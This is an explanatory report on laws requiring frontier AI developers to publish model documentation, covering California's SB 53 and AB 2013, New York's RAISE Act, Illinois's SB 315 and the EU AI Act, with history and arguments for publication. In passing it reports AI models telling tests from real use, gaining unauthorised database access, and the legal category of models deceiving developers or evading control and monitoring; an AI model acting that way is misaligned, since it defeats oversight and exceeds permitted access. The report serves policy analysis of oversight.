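# Mandatory model documentation for frontier AI developers: the case for, the case against and the evidence

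## What model documentation is and how it became a legal duty

Model documentation is a developer's written account of how it made an artificial intelligence (AI) model, what the model can and cannot do, how it performed in tests and what risks it carries. For years developers chose whether to write such accounts and what to include. The companies that build the most capable models now have less choice. California passed the first American law on the subject in 2025, and Illinois and New York now have similar ones, according to CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans*. The European Union's AI Act also contains transparency duties.

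### Frontier models, training compute and evaluations

These laws concern frontier models, which *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) defines as the most capable foundation models. A foundation model learns from a very broad body of data and can then serve many purposes, such as writing software, translating or answering questions about chemistry. The report's examples of frontier models, from March 2025, include Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek's R1 and OpenAI's o3, all of which newer models have since overtaken.

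A court cannot easily apply a phrase like "most capable", so legislators have used training compute, which can be counted. Training compute is the total number of additions and multiplications a developer's computers perform to adjust a model's weights, an enormous set of numbers, during training. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), usually called SB 53, sets the threshold at more than 10^26 operations, a 1 followed by 26 zeros, and counts later rounds of training along with the first. A cluster of computers performing 10^20 operations a second would take a million seconds, or about eleven and a half days, to reach 10^26.

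The amount of compute used to train a model is only a rough guide to what the model can do. Bommasani and colleagues call compute thresholds "often imperfect but necessary". To learn what a model can do, its developer has to test it. In an evaluation, the developer gives the model a series of tasks under fixed conditions and scores the results. Many evaluations measure useful skills such as mathematics or programming. Others test for dangerous ones, such as whether the model could help a person without scientific training make a biological weapon.

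The results are often inconclusive. According to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review guided by over 100 experts, several companies released models with additional safeguards in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices with such weapons. The report also warns that models now more often distinguish a test from real use, so a dangerous ability could go unnoticed before release.

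A system card is the document in which a developer reports all this when it releases a new model. It describes the model and its intended uses, the evaluations and their results, the risks the developer identified and the safeguards it added. In the biological weapons case, a reader would look in the system card for the test, the result that left the question open and the safeguard the developer chose in response. Shorter versions are usually called model cards.

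### Models, procedures and incidents

A system card describes one model, while a safety framework applies to all of a developer's models. The framework sets out which abilities the developer would regard as dangerous, how it tests for them and what it will do if it finds them. Bengio and colleagues count 12 companies that published or updated such a framework in 2025. A developer writes an incident report after an event such as a loss of control over a model that injures someone.

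The documents depend on one another. Readers can learn little from a test score in a system card unless the developer has set out in its framework, in advance, what score would count as dangerous. An incident report may reveal a mistake in the card. SB 53 covers all three, and a developer may use its system card as the "transparency report" that the law requires for each new frontier model.

Different readers see different documents. Under SB 53, developers publish the transparency report and the framework on their websites. Incident reports go to the state's Office of Emergency Services, as do summaries of the risks from models that a company uses internally. California's public records law does not give citizens access to these filings. Much of the later argument concerns this division between public and confidential documents. Customers, journalists and independent researchers can check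 a public document, but competitors and criminals can also read it. A confidential filing can include details that would be unsafe to publish, but the public has to trust the officials who read it. Redaction is a compromise in which the developer publishes the document without the sensitive passages and keeps the full version.

### What a disclosure duty leaves open

Suppose a developer discovers, a week before release, that its new model gives real help to people planning cyberattacks. If the law contains only a disclosure duty, the developer must report the finding but may then release the model. A safety standard would forbid the release until the developer had reduced the risk to a legally acceptable level. Under a licensing system, the developer would need permission from a public authority, as drug makers do for new medicines. Liability rules would let the developer decide but make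 it pay damages if the model later caused harm.

Statutes mix these. SB 53 is mainly a disclosure law, but it also requires large developers to comply with the frameworks they publish, so a company that breaks its own written commitments breaks the law. This differs from an ordinary safety standard because the company writes the commitments.

### From model cards to voluntary promises

The idea of a standard document for AI models comes from *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, 2018), written by a group based mostly at Google and presented at a conference in January 2019. The paper addresses models that work well for some people and badly for others, and does not cover weapons or loss of control. Commercial face recognition systems had failed to detect the face of Joy Buolamwini, a graduate student at the MIT Media Lab, and she and other researchers later showed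 that such systems made disproportionate errors on darker-skinned women. Faults like these came to light only after companies had put the systems to use. Makers of electronic components routinely supply datasheets that show how a part performs under different test conditions, and Mitchell and colleagues wanted something comparable for machine learning.

Their model card was a one- to two-page record with nine sections, including basic details, intended uses, the choice of metrics and test data, ethical considerations and caveats. Its core was test results reported separately for each group of people. One of the paper's two worked examples is a model that detects smiles in photographs. A high average score for such a model could hide a high error rate for, say, older women. The cards were meant for engineers, policymakers and the people affected by a model's outputs.

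"Model Cards for Model Reporting" tried to persuade developers to publish documentation, arguing that they would benefit because customers could compare models and choose the right one. It also conceded that a card need not reveal private information or proprietary training techniques, and that a full account of the training data might not be possible. This concession has recurred in debates about model documentation ever since.

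The name "transparency report" has a separate origin, in social media and telecommunications. *Foundation Model Transparency Reports*, a 2024 paper by Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues, traces the practice to 2010, when Google first published figures on government requests for user information and content removal. Six companies produced such reports in 2012, and more than 60 did by 2015, after Edward Snowden's disclosures about American surveillance. The reports were hard to compare because each company chose what to measure and how. The paper proposes a standard version for AI developers, to be established while the industry is young and before outsiders have to document the harm, as they did with social media.

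In July 2023 Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made voluntary commitments to the White House. They promised, among other things, to publish reports on what their systems can do, where they fall short and which uses suit them, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's summary, *White House Announces Voluntary AI Governance Commitments from Seven Leading Companies* (2023). Eight more companies joined in September, as the White House announced in *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023).

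In May 2024, the UK and South Korean governments secured a wider agreement at a summit in Seoul. The UK government counted 16 signatories, including companies from China and the United Arab Emirates. *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) committed them to publish a safety framework on severe risks before the next summit, in France, and, in extreme cases, not to develop or deploy a model whose risks they could not sufficiently reduce. Documentation had remained voluntary throughout the previous five years, but its purpose had shifted from showing whether a model suits a given use to showing whether it could contribute to a catastrophe.

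### SB 1047, the veto and SB 53

California's first attempt at a binding law, SB 1047, would have required much more than documentation. Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced the bill in February 2024. Its original text would have made developers test their most powerful models before release and determine that the models lacked hazardous capabilities (Lima-Strong, 2025, *California Signed A Landmark AI Safety Law. What To Know About SB53*).

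The version that the legislature passed in late August, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), asked for reasonable care instead. It was still a demanding bill:

- A developer could not release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", such as mass casualties from a biological weapon or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure.
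- Before training began, the developer had to have the means to shut the model down completely.
- From 2026 an outside auditor would check compliance every year.
- The attorney general could sue for damages and, where a violation caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety, for a penalty of up to 10% of the cost of the computing power used in training, or 30% for a repeated violation.

The bill would also have required developers to publish redacted copies of their safety protocols and audit reports. Developers would have had to file a statement of compliance within 30 days after a model's first release, but they would not have needed a licence or an official's approval to release it.

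The bill divided Silicon Valley. Gluck (2024) reports in *California Gov. Gavin Newsom Vetoes High-Profile AI Bill* that OpenAI was among those who resisted it. Industry groups argued that it would stifle innovation. Singer and Phillips-Robins (2025) write in *California Just Passed the First U.S. Frontier AI Law* that critics objected to new liability for harms, the shutdown requirement, and a rule that cloud computing providers verify their customers' identities.

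Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. In his veto message, Newsom (2024) objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, although smaller, specialised ones might be just as dangerous, and that it could therefore give the public "a false sense of security". He also objected that it did not take into account whether anyone used a model in a high-risk setting. But he agreed with Wiener that the state could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting, and he wrote that "safety protocols must be adopted". He asked for a law with a firmer basis in evidence.

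He asked three scholars, Fei-Fei Li, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar and Jennifer Tour Chayes, to supply that basis. Their working group published the California Report in June 2025. The report took no side on any particular bill, but it recommended public disclosure as part of a "trust but verify" approach. Wiener had already introduced SB 53 by then, and his office revised it to follow the recommendations more closely. The legislature's stated reason for turning a voluntary practice into a duty was that, although the major developers already published safety frameworks, not all of them reported consistently or fully enough to protect the public.

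Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after the veto. Anthropic had supported it. Meta, Alphabet, OpenAI and the trade group TechNet had lobbied against it and said they preferred uniform federal rules, according to The San Francisco Standard's *Newsom signs AI safety law opposed by Meta, Google, OpenAI* (2025). Collin McCune of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz found some of its provisions thoughtful but objected mainly to the precedent of states taking the lead instead of Congress.

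CalMatters calls SB 53 a compromise that requires transparency but gives up regulatory control. The law dropped the earlier bill's compulsory audits, shutdown requirement and ban on unreasonably risky releases. It kept the threshold of 10^26 operations, even though Newsom's main complaint a year earlier had been the focus on the largest models. It also limited the heavier duties to developers with more than $500 million in revenue, and the legislature noted only that smaller developers' models might need their own law in future. The two bills therefore covered much the same models, and the weight of the duties seems to have mattered more than the choice of models in deciding which bill became law.

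Supporters of mandatory publication argue that governments and the public need reliable, comparable information about the most capable models, and that developers will not provide it consistently unless the law requires it. Opponents argue that developers already publish much of what is useful, and that a mandate adds costs, puts secrets at risk and encourages states to adopt differing rules without making anyone much safer. A third group argues that disclosure alone is too weak, because a company can report a danger and release the model anyway. This group wants binding standards, independent testing and a power to order a shutdown. Newsom moved towards this position with the proposals described in Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026).

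## What the laws require when a new model is released

A company that offers a new frontier model across the United States and Europe in early 2027 will have to comply with two California laws, one New York law, one Illinois law and the European Union's AI Act. The three state laws on frontier models share most of their wording and require the developer to publish its main documents. The AI Act requires much more detail, but the developer gives nearly all of it to officials or business customers.

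### What SB 53 requires of every frontier developer

SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. The law firm DLA Piper predicted in a note to clients, *California law mandates increased developer transparency for large AI models* (2025), that it would be the broadest public transparency law for AI developers in the country. The law covers any company that has trained a model above the 10^26 threshold or has begun a training run intended to exceed it.

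Such a company must publish a transparency report on its website before or at the moment it deploys a new frontier model or a substantially modified version of an old one. The California Legislature requires seven items:

- the developer's website
- a way for people to contact the developer
- the model's release date
- the languages it supports
- the kinds of output it produces, such as text or images
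- its intended uses
- any general restrictions or conditions on its use

A developer could fit all this on one page. The list includes no test results or risk assessment. It also omits training compute, so a reader cannot tell from the report whether the model is over the threshold. From 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend updates to the law's definitions every year and consider whether outsiders could verify which companies and models the definitions cover.

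To "deploy" a model means to make it available to a third party for use, modification, copying or combination with other software, so a release to a few selected customers counts. Providing the model to an outside laboratory mainly for evaluation does not count, and neither does use by the developer's own staff, however extensive. The law does not define "substantially modified", so each large developer decides when a change is big enough to need a new report and must explain in its framework how it decides.

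### What large developers add

The $500 million revenue threshold applies to the combined revenue of a developer and its affiliates in the previous calendar year. A large developer's transparency report must also summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk from the model, the results, the extent to which outside evaluators took part, and the other steps the developer took to follow its framework.

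Catastrophic risk here means only a foreseeable and material risk that the model will contribute, in a single incident, to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The model must do so by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, by carrying out a cyberattack or a crime such as murder or theft without meaningful human oversight, or by evading the control of its developer or user. This seems to exclude a cyberattack that criminals direct closely with a model's help, however much damage it does, and a long series of small frauds that add up to billions. A developer can leave such risks out of its report and still comply.

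The framework must cover ten topics, including the thresholds at which a model's abilities could pose a catastrophic risk, the safeguards that follow from them, the protection of unreleased weights against theft, and the risk that a model used inside the company will circumvent oversight. The developer chooses the thresholds. It must review the framework at least once a year and, within 30 days of making a material change, publish the new version with a justification.

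Large developers must submit the confidential summaries of risks from internal use every three months, unless they specify another reasonable schedule. If a company uses a model only internally, such a summary may be the only document about that model that anyone outside the company sees.

### False statements, redactions, incidents and penalties

Frontier developers may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage that risk. Large developers also may not make such statements about whether they follow their frameworks. The ban does not apply to statements made in good faith that were reasonable in the circumstances. This exception would probably protect a company that honestly misread an ambiguous test, but it would not protect one that reported a test it never ran.

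Developers may redact what they publish where this is necessary to protect trade secrets, their cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. They do not need an official's approval, but they must describe what kind of information they removed and why, as far as the reason for secrecy allows, and keep the unredacted text for five years.

All frontier developers, whatever their revenue, must report critical safety incidents. They have 15 days after discovering an incident to tell the Office of Emergency Services. If it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they have 24 hours to tell a suitable authority, such as the police. The definition of an incident is again narrow. Developers have to report the theft of a frontier model's weights, or loss of control over a model, only if it results in death or bodily injury. If a model deceives its own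 developer to get round controls or monitoring, the developer has to report it even if nobody is hurt, but only if it happens outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour and shows materially increased catastrophic risk. From January 2027 the Office will give the legislature and the governor a yearly report of anonymised, aggregated information on these incidents.

SB 53 also protects employees who work on these risks. A developer may not punish them for reporting a specific and substantial danger or a breach of the law, and it must tell them their rights. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel for these reports.

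Under California's SB 53, the attorney general can seek civil penalties only from large developers, of up to $1 million per violation depending on its severity. A smaller frontier developer that publishes no transparency report also breaks the law, but SB 53 itself provides no civil penalty for it.

### Training data under AB 2013

SB 53 does not cover training data, because California already had a law on it, AB 2013, from 2024. AB 2013 has no compute or revenue threshold. It applies to anyone who makes a generative AI system available to Californians, free or paid, and to anyone who substantially modifies one. A substantial modification is an update that materially changes how the system works or performs, including through fine-tuning (further training of an existing model). A small company that fine-tunes somebody else's model and offers the result to the public must therefore provide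 its own documentation.

Since 1 January 2026, California's AB 2013 has required developers to post documentation about their training data on their websites before each release. *California AB 2013 (AI Training Data)* (2024), a copy of the law in AGORA's online archive of AI legislation, lists twelve items that the documentation must cover. These include who owns the datasets, whether the developer bought or licensed them, when it collected them, and whether they contain copyrighted works or personal information. The developer must also describe any cleaning of the data and state whether it used synthetic (computer-generated) data. A "high-level summary" is enough, and the number of data points may be a general range.

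The law exempts systems whose sole purpose is security or flying aircraft, and defence systems available only to a federal entity. It has no penalty clause. In 2025 the legislature restated the main section in a tidying-up bill, AGORA's *California AB-1170, SEC. 35 (Generative AI Training Data Documentation 2025)* (2025), and kept all twelve items.

### New York's RAISE Act

Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act on 19 December 2025 and a substantial amendment on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. She had complained that the original imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity", as Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) reports, and the legislature agreed to align it with California's SB 53. The amending bill,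 the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, replaced the original article with a text that follows SB 53 almost word for word and takes effect on 1 January 2027.

New York's thresholds, transparency report, redaction rules and ban on false statements are the same as California's. Its deadline for reporting incidents is much shorter, at 72 hours after a developer determines that an incident has occurred or learns enough to reasonably believe that one has. New York also requires large developers to describe "in detail" how they handle each topic in the framework, whereas California requires only a description of their approach. Large developers need the state's agreement to file their internal-use summaries less often than every three months.

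New York also requires a disclosure statement. From January, no large developer may develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state without a current one on file with a new office in the Department of Financial Services. The law requires the statement to cover the company's names, addresses, main owners and contacts but not the safety of its models, so it works as a register rather than a licence. Developers renew the statement every two years and share the cost of running the office. The office can fine a company $1,000 for each day without a valid statement.

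The attorney general can seek penalties from large developers for other violations, up to $1 million for the first and $3 million for later ones. The New York office can also make rules, and the New York State Senate's text allows it to consider further reporting or publication requirements, so a developer's duties there could grow without a new law.

### Illinois and the first compulsory audit

Governor JB Pritzker signed Illinois's SB 315 on 6 July 2026. The law made Illinois the first state to require independent audits of frontier developers, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). SB 315 takes effect on 1 January 2027, but its framework and audit requirements begin a year later.

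The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* sets no such delay for the transparency report. During 2027, a large developer must therefore summarise risk assessments made under its framework, although Illinois will not yet require it to have one. This inconsistency is mostly theoretical, because California and New York will already require a framework from the same companies. Illinois also requires the risk summaries to be machine-readable, so that software can extract and compare them.

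Each year, an auditor will check whether the developer has substantially complied with the law's section on frameworks and transparency, including the duty to follow its own framework, and will assess the developer's internal controls. The auditor and the developer must not have a financial interest in each other, and the auditor's payment must not depend on the result. The auditor can see unredacted documents, but the developer can require the auditor to read them on the premises and take no copies. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a redacted copy and a summary of the findings.

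Like New York, Illinois requires incident reports within 72 hours and a disclosure statement from large developers, renewed every year. Both states allow penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. All three states allow for a future federal system. California and New York can let developers meet a suitable federal rule on incident reports instead of the state's own. Illinois can do the same for its whole act, but only if the federal rule also requires an independent audit.

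Lawyers disagree about how much the three laws differ. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) calls them "substantially harmonized" and a de facto national standard, while Skadden describes an emerging patchwork. The first description fits better for the report that accompanies a release, since one document can satisfy all three states. The laws differ mainly in what developers must file with officials and how quickly.

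### The European Union's AI Act

The AI Act's duties for general-purpose AI models, its term for roughly what American law calls foundation models, have applied since 2 August 2025, with special rules for models already on the market, according to the European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024). The EU amended the act in July 2026 through a package called the Digital Omnibus. The consolidated text in the European Commission's *Article 53* requires a company that provides such a model to:

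- keep technical documentation on the model, its training, its testing and its evaluation results, and give it on request to national authorities or to the AI Office, the Commission body that supervises these models
- give information to firms that want to build the model into their own products
- have a policy for complying with EU copyright law
- publish a summary of the content it used for training, on a template from the AI Office

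Under the EU AI Act, only the training summary has to be public. The technical documentation is far more detailed than anything SB 53 requires. Annex XI of the act, reproduced at artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires it to cover how the provider obtained, selected and cleaned its data, how much computing power and time the training took, and how much energy the model consumed. Providers have to give this documentation to the authorities only on request, and the authorities must keep it confidential.

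Firms that build on a model, which the EU calls downstream providers, receive a separate set of information. The list in Annex XII of the *EU AI Act* begins with the model's intended tasks, its acceptable use policies, its release date and how it works with other hardware and software. A company that builds a medical assistant on someone else's model needs these facts to understand the model's limits and meet its own duties under the act.

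Providers can show compliance through the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025. The Code's Transparency Chapter (European Commission, 2025) covers the documentation that all general-purpose models need and includes a Model Documentation Form, a template for recording this information in one place. Signing the Code is voluntary, but a provider that does not sign must show the Commission by other adequate means that it complies.

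Heavier duties apply to models with "systemic risk". The European Commission presumes that a model belongs to this group if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold, according to its *General FAQ*. Article 52, reproduced in Hannes Snellman's *CHAPTER V*, requires the provider to notify the Commission within two weeks of the model meeting the condition, or of learning that it will. *Article 55*, reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires the provider to evaluate the model, including through adversarial testing, which means deliberately trying to make it fail or misbehave. The provider must also assess and reduce systemic risks, protect the model against cyberattack, and report serious incidents to the AI Office without undue delay. Open-source developers are normally exempt from the technical and downstream documentation, but not if their model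 carries systemic risk.

Both laws regulate developers' conduct as well as their documentation. California's SB 53 requires a large developer to describe how it reduces risk and to keep to that description, whereas Article 55 of the EU AI Act directly requires developers to reduce risk. Fines under the EU Act can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and have been possible since 2 August 2026, according to the compliance website RiskTemplate (2026).

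The two systems therefore inform different people. A journalist in Paris who wants to know how a developer assessed the danger of biological weapons can find a summary in the document the developer published for California, but Article 53 does not entitle the public to one. An official at the AI Office can ask for the underlying evaluation results, which SB 53 does not require the developer to give California's authorities. The table compares the main provisions.

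| | California | New York | Illinois | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main law | SB 53 | RAISE Act | SB 315 | AI Act |
| Start date | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; framework and audit in 2028 | 2 August 2025; fines from 2 August 2026 |
| Models covered | Over 10^26 operations | Over 10^26 operations | Over 10^26 operations | All general-purpose models |
| Heavier duties | Revenue over $500 million | Revenue over $500 million | Revenue over $500 million | Systemic risk, presumed over 10^25 operations |
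| Public at release | Transparency report | Transparency report | Transparency report with machine-readable risk summaries | Training-content summary |
| Training data | Twelve public items (AB 2013) | Not covered | Not covered | Public summary; details to authorities on request |
| Confidential documents | Internal-use risk summaries | Internal-use risk summaries | Internal-use risk summaries | Technical documentation |
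| Incident reports | 15 days; 24 hours if danger is imminent | 72 hours; 24 hours if danger is imminent | 72 hours; 24 hours if danger is imminent | Without undue delay |
| Independent audit | No | No | Yearly | Not in Articles 53 or 55 |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million | 3% of turnover or €15 million |

The state penalties in the last row apply only to large developers.

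### One model, two companies

Suppose an American company trains a model with 3 × 10^26 operations and releases it in February 2027 in all three states and the EU. Its training compute is three times the American threshold and thirty times the European one, so every law in the table applies. The documents the states require depend on the company's 2026 revenue. The next table lists the required documents for a company with $2 billion in revenue and for one with $100 million, including affiliates' revenue.

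| Document | Recipient | $2 billion company | $100 million company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | Public | Yes | No |
| Disclosure statements | New York and Illinois agencies | Yes | No |
| Notice to staff of whistleblower rights | Safety staff | Yes | Yes |
| Notification of a systemic-risk model | European Commission | Yes | Yes |
| Appointment of an EU representative | The representative | Yes | Yes |
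| Copyright policy | Article 53 does not require publication | Yes | Yes |
| Technical documentation, with evaluations and adversarial tests | AI Office and national authorities, on request | Yes | Yes |
| Information for downstream providers | Firms that build on the model | Yes | Yes |
| Transparency report | Public | Seven basic items and four risk summaries | Seven basic items |
| AB 2013 training-data documentation | Public | Yes | Yes |
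| EU training-content summary | Public | Yes | Yes |
| Internal-use risk summaries, normally every three months | Agencies in all three states | Yes | No |
| Incident reports, if an incident occurs | State agencies and the AI Office | Yes | Yes |
| Audit report, from 2028 | Public, with redactions; Illinois agency and attorney general | Yes | No |

The company needs the representative because it is based outside the EU, as Hogan Lovells' *Obligations of providers of general-purpose AI models* (2024) explains. A company that signs the Code of Practice's separate safety and security chapter agrees to send further reports to the AI Office.

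The larger company can combine several of these documents. All three states accept a system card as the transparency report if it contains the required items and, for Illinois, the risk summaries are machine-readable. One framework can serve California and New York if it is detailed enough for New York. Incident reports are harder to combine because the company would have to notify each state separately. In practice, it would follow the 72-hour deadline for all of them.

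In the United States, the $100 million company must publish only the seven basic items and the training-data documentation. It does not have to report whether its model could help someone build a weapon, even though the model is identical to the larger company's. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee described SB 53 as "very light-touch" in its analysis, which seems fair for a company of this size. In Europe, the company has the same duties as the larger one, because the EU duties in the table do not depend on revenue.

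The possible penalties differ even more. If the $2 billion company failed to publish a transparency report, each of the three states could seek up to $1 million for a first violation, for a total of $3 million, or 0.15% of the company's annual revenue. The maximum EU fine for a breach of the AI Act would be $60 million. The smaller company would face no civil penalty under the state laws, but its maximum EU fine would be €15 million, more than a tenth of its revenue.

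If the smaller company's revenue rose to $600 million during 2027, it would become a large frontier developer on 1 January 2028, because the state laws use the previous calendar year's revenue. It would then need a published framework and disclosure statements, and its duty under Illinois law to hire an auditor would begin 90 days later, at the end of March.

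## The case for requiring publication

The California Report of June 2025 makes the fullest case for a publication duty. Bommasani and colleagues call its approach "trust but verify". The state trusts developers, who know their models best, to design and describe their own safety practices, and an independent party then checks their claims. Publication is mainly part of the first step, but it also lets outsiders test claims they would not otherwise see.

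### What developers know and outsiders do not

A developer chooses a model's training data, runs its tests and sees it fail, while everyone else sees only the finished product. The developer also earns money from the model, so it has a reason to keep bad results quiet. Supporters of a legal requirement to publish argue that companies will not reliably release such results voluntarily, and that customers, researchers and officials would make better decisions if they had them.

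All of these premises can be tested against evidence, and few people dispute the imbalance itself. A writer from Fathom, a group that promotes independent verification of AI, complains in the Washington Examiner's *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate* that the public relies almost entirely on what developers choose to reveal. As evidence that companies hold back, Bommasani and colleagues cite a 2024 index in which 14 major developers scored an average of 31% for openness about how they reduce risks. A duty to publish cannot, however, reveal a danger that nobody has looked for. Bommasani and colleagues concede that developers can disclose only what they have found out, and that they do not fully understand a technology this new.

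Bommasani and colleagues use tobacco and oil as examples of what happens when companies keep such knowledge to themselves. In 1954 an American Cancer Society study found a 52% higher death rate among smokers. Tobacco companies' own research confirmed the harm, but they paid for public statements that stressed uncertainty, and one executive wrote that "doubt is our product". The first federal regulation, in 1966, required only a one-line warning on each packet that smoking "may be hazardous to your health". The companies had lobbied for that line over stronger warnings, such as the skull and crossbones proposed in South Dakota. Lawsuits eventually exposed the internal evidence, and a 1998 settlement cost the companies an estimated $200 billion to $240 billion over 25 years.

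The oil industry was warned in 1968, when a report commissioned by the American Petroleum Institute linked rising carbon dioxide to higher temperatures and melting ice caps. An engineer later told the industry's own task force that climate change could "bring world economic growth to a halt". Six months after that, in 1980, the institute published a booklet that played down the danger.

Bommasani and colleagues say they do not attribute the same motives to AI companies. The two cases show that companies can know about a danger and mislead the public about it, but they are weaker evidence that a duty to publish would have helped. Independent scientists had published the link between smoking and cancer in the early 1950s, and cigarette packets carried a compulsory warning from 1966, so smokers lacked an honest admission from the manufacturers more than they lacked published evidence. Bommasani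 and colleagues conclude that transparency is necessary but insufficient. Their three success stories, pesticide regulation, building codes and seat belts, all involve binding standards. For example, American carmakers had to install seat belts from 1968, not just report whether they had.

### Evidence before rules

Governments also face what the California Report, borrowing from an international scientific review, calls an "evidence dilemma". They may impose useless rules if they regulate early, on limited evidence, but harm may occur while they wait for better evidence. Supporters propose starting with disclosure rules, which produce evidence, because companies hold much of the information legislators need and a mistaken disclosure rule probably does less damage than a mistaken safety standard.

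Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) apply this reasoning to SB 53 in *Trust but Verify*, a report for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. They describe the law as an attempt to ease the dilemma by generating evidence for later policies. In the year after it passed, they write, some hypothetical risks became documented ones, as models exploited unknown software flaws and gained unauthorised access to databases. They call the law a critical first step and want California to expand its capacity to evaluate models and ensure it receives enough information about serious incidents.

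The Carnegie report's endorsement of the California Report is not independent, because several people worked on both. Scott Singer was a lead writer of each, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar co-led the California Report and helped write the Carnegie one. Cuéllar has since joined Anthropic, and Dean Ball, who advised on the Carnegie report, has moved to OpenAI. Michael Chen, who also contributed to it, now works at the California Office of Emergency Services, which receives the developers' confidential filings. According to its notes, all three did their work on the Carnegie report before they moved.

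Bommasani and colleagues use the early internet to illustrate the danger of waiting. In 1988 Robert Tappan Morris, a graduate student at Cornell, released a program meant to count the machines on the network. It copied itself out of control and compromised 5–10% of them within a day. Morris was convicted, but the insecure design remained and became harder to change as commercial use grew. This is a good argument for acting early but a poor one for disclosure in particular, because researchers had been publishing warnings about computer security since at least 1976.

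The system cards of 2025 give the argument better support. That spring OpenAI reported that its models were close to being able to help novices create known biological threats. Anthropic added safeguards to Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out that the model needed them, and Google reported that Gemini 2.5 Pro had reached its early warning threshold for help with cyberattacks. Bommasani and colleagues cited all three documents as signs that the risks were growing. In July State Senator Scott Wiener quoted their passage in *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure* to justify widening his bill, SB 53. The following year Scott Wisor of the nonprofit Secure AI testified to Illinois legislators that three leading companies had reported that their models could give meaningful help with a biological weapon, according to Shaw Local's *Bill regulating powerful AI models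 advances* (2026).

So legislators do use these documents. But the companies published the 2025 cards voluntarily, which leaves open whether the public needs a law to get them. A company might also disclose less after seeing lawmakers use its candour as a reason to regulate it, and a legal duty to publish would offer some protection against that.

Whether more evidence leads to better rules is another empirical question, and the answer depends on who reads the evidence. Bailey (2026), in *America Is Improvising Its Way Through AI Governance*, argues that American officials cannot reliably measure the dangers of frontier AI, have not agreed how to respond to them and lack an institution that could do either job. If he is right, officials could receive excellent documents and still not know how to use them.

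### Promises that the state can enforce

A company that breaks a voluntary safety promise may suffer some bad publicity. If the law requires the company to publish the promise and forbids it to lie about keeping that promise, the attorney general can take the company to court. Wiener presented SB 53 as a way to turn developers' existing commitments into law.

Anthropic's *The need for transparency in Frontier AI* (July 2025) made the same argument. It proposed requiring large developers to publish a safety framework and a system card, and making it illegal to lie about compliance with the framework. Anthropic argued that existing whistleblower protections could then apply to an employee who exposed such a lie, because the employee would be reporting a breach of the law. Anthropic also wanted to prevent companies from withdrawing their voluntary disclosures later, when models had become more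 powerful.

Anthropic's *Proposed Frontier Model Transparency Framework* would require each developer to name an officer responsible for the framework and to certify publicly that the company follows it. The attorney general could seek civil penalties for material violations, but the company would have 30 days to correct them. The proposal covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, and significant harm from models acting against their developers' and users' intentions. It does not cover cyberattacks that people direct with a model's help.

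Members of the public cannot sue under SB 53 over a false statement of this kind, but employees can sue a developer that retaliates against them for speaking out, according to the National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026).

The threat of a penalty works only if the promise is definite enough to break, somebody notices the breach, and the penalty is severe enough to deter. Researchers can test each condition, for instance by counting how many commitments in a published framework name a measurable threshold and a definite response. A promise only to "consider appropriate safeguards" commits a developer to almost nothing, and the prospect of a penalty gives its lawyers a reason to prefer that kind of wording. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025)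 points out that enforcement depends on media reports, whistleblowers' tips and the attorney general's suspicions. California has begun to address verification separately. Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026) reports that in September 2026 Newsom signed laws that set standards for independent verification organisations and create a registry of evaluators.

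### A common rule for competitors

If a developer spends an extra month testing its model and publishes worrying results, it loses a month of sales and gets bad press, while a rival with a similar model can avoid both by releasing at once with a page of marketing. Each company might prefer that both publish, but neither wants to go first. Requiring both to publish removes the penalty for going first, which is what Wiener means by "a level playing field". Bommasani and colleagues go further and expect a "race to the top" once outsiders can see and verify who has the best safety practices.

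The argument is sound for publication, but a disclosure law fully addresses only one of the careful company's two disadvantages. The rival must now publish its results too, but it need not spend a month obtaining them, because SB 53 does not prescribe any particular test or duration. If the rival reports a quick, reassuring evaluation, the careful company is still a month behind, and it makes up for the delay only if readers can tell a thorough evaluation from a superficial one and reward the thorough one.

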